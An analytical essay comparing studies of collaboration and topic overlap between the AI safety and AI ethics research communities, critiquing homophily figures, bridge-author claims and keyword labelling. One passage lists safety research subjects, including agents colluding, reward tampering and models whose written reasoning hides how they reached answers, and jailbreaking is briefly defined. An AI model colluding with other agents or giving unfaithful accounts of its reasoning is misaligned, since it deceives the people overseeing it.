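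Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. In an invented network, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan work mainly on safety, while Eva, Femi and Gita work on ethics. Each of the ten links is one paper by two people:

- safety with safety (5): Ana–Ben, Ben–Chloe, Ana–Dan, Ben–Dan, Chloe–Dan;
- ethics with ethics (3): Eva–Femi, Femi–Gita, Eva–Gita;
- safety with ethics (2): Dan–Eva, Dan–Femi.

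Eight of the ten links are within a field, so homophily is 80 per cent. The figure for each field alone is lower, because each field's total includes the two links between the fields. Safety researchers take part in seven links, five of them internal (71 per cent), and ethics researchers take part in five, three of them internal (60 per cent).

### Four collaborations in five

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and the others are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure machine learning. They kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one term from their lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then discarded papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. The network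 covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

Overall homophily was 83.1 per cent, with 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 85.8 per cent, and it reached 90.7 per cent when they removed the top 400. The researchers with the most co-authors therefore also account for much of the collaboration between the two communities.

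They also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. In the invented network, Ana can reach Gita through Dan and then Eva, and every such chain runs through Dan. According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for over 85 per cent of these bridging connections. In the detailed results, the 5 per cent are people, and the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the chains. Roytburg and Miller infer that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals and would easily break.

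### What the 83 per cent counts

All these figures depend on keywords. A paper with only safety terms counts as pure safety, one with only ethics terms counts as pure ethics, and the rest are mixed. Roytburg and Miller label each author by applying the same rule to all of that person's papers together. But the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on fairness that mentions testing becomes mixed, and so does everyone who wrote it. This is one reason 51 per cent of the authors in the network count as mixed. The language model also classified each paper by field, but Roytburg and Miller based their labels on the keywords.

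Judging by its published percentages, the study evidently sorted every link into three kinds (safety to safety, ethics to ethics, and safety to ethics), with no separate category for links to mixed authors. Suppose 100 links join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. For 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links to be internal, there must be 277 internal safety links, since 277/377 = 0.735. The same reasoning gives 214 internal ethics links. Overall homophily is then (277 + 214)/(277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 per cent, which matches the published figure. This method reproduces all ten overall figures in the results to within a tenth of a percentage point.

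Roytburg and Miller can't have left out all the mixed authors, either. By their rule, a pure safety researcher has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics researcher only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. Without mixed authors, homophily would therefore be 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to safety or ethics, presumably whichever they lean towards. If so, 83.1 per cent is the share of collaborations between people who lean the same way, although the paper describes them as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

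Measured homophily depends heavily on how researchers who publish in both fields are classified. Dan, for example, has written three safety papers and two ethics papers. Counting him as a safety researcher gives a homophily of 80 per cent. Excluding him gives 100 per cent, and putting him in a third group, so that all his links cross a boundary, gives 50 per cent.

The method itself produces some of the homophily. About 51 per cent of the links would stay inside a field if labels had nothing to do with who works with whom, compared with the 83 per cent observed. Part of this gap arises because a joint paper gives both its authors the same keywords, which pushes their labels in the same direction. Two students whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels 1,000 times, but this cannot detect the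 problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers. A better test would label each person by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

The finding about bridges is weak. With shuffled labels, the top 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains, compared with 88.1 per cent with the real ones. Chains of co-authors mostly run through prolific people, whatever they write about. Roytburg and Miller say that removing top authors damages the real network much faster than the shuffled ones, but their figures do not support this. After they removed 200 authors, the top group's share of the chains fell to 50.8 per cent in the real network and 47.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

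Roytburg and Miller's measurements of distance are better evidence of a gap. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. Yet only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are connected at that distance, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. By seven steps, the difference between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. The separation is probably real but moderate. They did not measure any other pair of neighbouring specialisms, such as computer vision and language processing, so their figures do not show whether it is unusual.

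The separation in these data also does not exactly match the one between the two communities. FAccT and AIES supplied only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so at least 1,610 of the 2,959 pure ethics papers came from technical conferences. A researcher who measures gender bias in a translation system may never have been to FAccT. The collection also leaves out safety work published as preprints, company reports or forum posts.

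### Subjects in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed papers as ethics or safety according to their source. The ethics collection is all 1,770 papers that AIES and FAccT had published by July 2025. The 1,780 safety papers consist of 383 from an earlier review and 1,397 from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from a list made for its own field and then from both fields' lists combined. They treated an ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or a safety paper that fitted an ethics category, as evidence of overlap.

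Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one community's papers. Ethics papers covered software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. Safety papers covered attackers who tamper with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

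The two fields shared seven kinds of risk and at least five kinds of remedy. Both study weak governance, secrecy about training data, and systems that fail when conditions change. Since about 2024, ethics researchers have also studied jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Even on shared subjects, their purposes differ. Both fields use autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to re-encode data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to look for bias in what a model has learned, while safety researchers use them to look for concepts that people can interpret. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

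Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested whether the fields were converging by using a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers from the same year has risen. Safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper more than ethics papers have moved towards the average safety paper.

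Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. The technology has changed too, and a safety paper about a chatbot's effect on its users shares much more vocabulary with a paper on discrimination than a safety paper about a robot arm does, even if its writers have never read any AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their collections leave out blog posts and work on ethics in other journals, that titles and abstracts can't show how deeply a paper engages with a subject, and that they did not study funding or relations between people.

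### What earlier reviews found in each literature

The 383 safety papers come from *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025). They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research up to 1 November 2023 and sorted the results into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, for example when mislabelled training data makes a classifier unreliable. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary engineering safety, as practised in aviation, and that presenting it as being about extinction puts off people who could contribute.

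The search method partly determined what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review found. They searched scholarly databases for "safe", "robust" and "align", which returned a lot of work on robust classifiers by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. They note that the search did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review is good evidence that the peer-reviewed literature on safe AI is broad, but weak evidence about what the AI safety community cares about.

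In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues classified the 224 papers from the conference's first four years. Fairness came up in 69 per cent, accountability and transparency in 26 per cent each, and "long-term impact" in 17 per cent, though the most common subject in that last category was trust and disinformation. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made data set, 13 used COMPAS. They also emailed a survey to 918 people connected with the conference, and 60 replied. Two-thirds of those who described their politics chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". This gives some support to the charge that the field leans left, but with so few replies the proportions are uncertain. Some respondents named safety when asked which further values the conference should address.

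Not all FAccT papers are critical of AI's social effects. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) classed a quarter of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 as agnostic about whether AI affects some groups worse than others. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), by Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, found 235 full papers from FAccT and AIES that used the word "trustworthiness", but only 43 met its criteria for dealing with the subject, so sorting papers by keyword can mislead. Those 43 mostly favoured technical qualities such as robustness over social ones. Some of the overlap that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found may therefore be between engineers who submit to different conferences.

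Both literatures had a gap in their work on policy. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in safety research after 2015 but a severe lack of work on concrete policies. Laufer and colleagues found that FAccT papers on accountability mostly proposed ways for companies to govern themselves and offered little on regulation.

### Separate people, similar subjects

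Researchers can work on the same problems without working together. If two teams publish separately on jailbreaking, one worried about racist abuse and the other about weapons, their abstracts would raise the similarity score, but their author lists would raise homophily. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. However, they pooled six years of papers to calculate homophily, so their study can't show whether the two communities are also collaborating more over time.

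Co-authorship also reveals little about why people stay apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers deal with the tension between the fields:

- In radical confrontation, they try mainly to discredit the other side.
- In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement, for example by saying they would rather concentrate on technical work.
- In compartmentalized coexistence, they share an institution but divide up the subjects, as at the Partnership on AI.
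- In critical bridging, they state where they disagree and look for work they can still do jointly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging, especially agreeing on shared problems before trying to reconcile values. They think careful confrontation can be useful because it exposes whose evidence counts, while disengagement avoids conflict but leaves caricatures uncorrected. Coexistence lets each field rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. They concede that they may underrate confrontation where a compromise would mainly help companies look responsible. The categories describe particular actions better than people or groups. In 2023, for example, Gebru and her co-authors criticized the pause letter and endorsed several of its proposals in the same statement.

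Only bridging is likely to produce a joint paper, such as the safe-harbour proposal. The other three all appear in a co-authorship network as the same absence of links.

Citations could help to fill this gap, since people cite work by strangers and opponents. Nobody appears to have published a full count of how often the two fields cite each other. Laufer and colleagues came closest, by mapping FAccT papers up to 2021 together with the papers they cited and those that cited them. None of the ten largest clusters was about AI safety, although the citation data were incomplete. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* describes a project to map citations within AI ethics. The students who wrote the LessWrong post decided against using citations, partly because a citation can be praise or criticism. For example, the pause letter's first reference was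 to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A citation count would record that as a link between the fields, although the paper's authors publicly rejected the letter within days.
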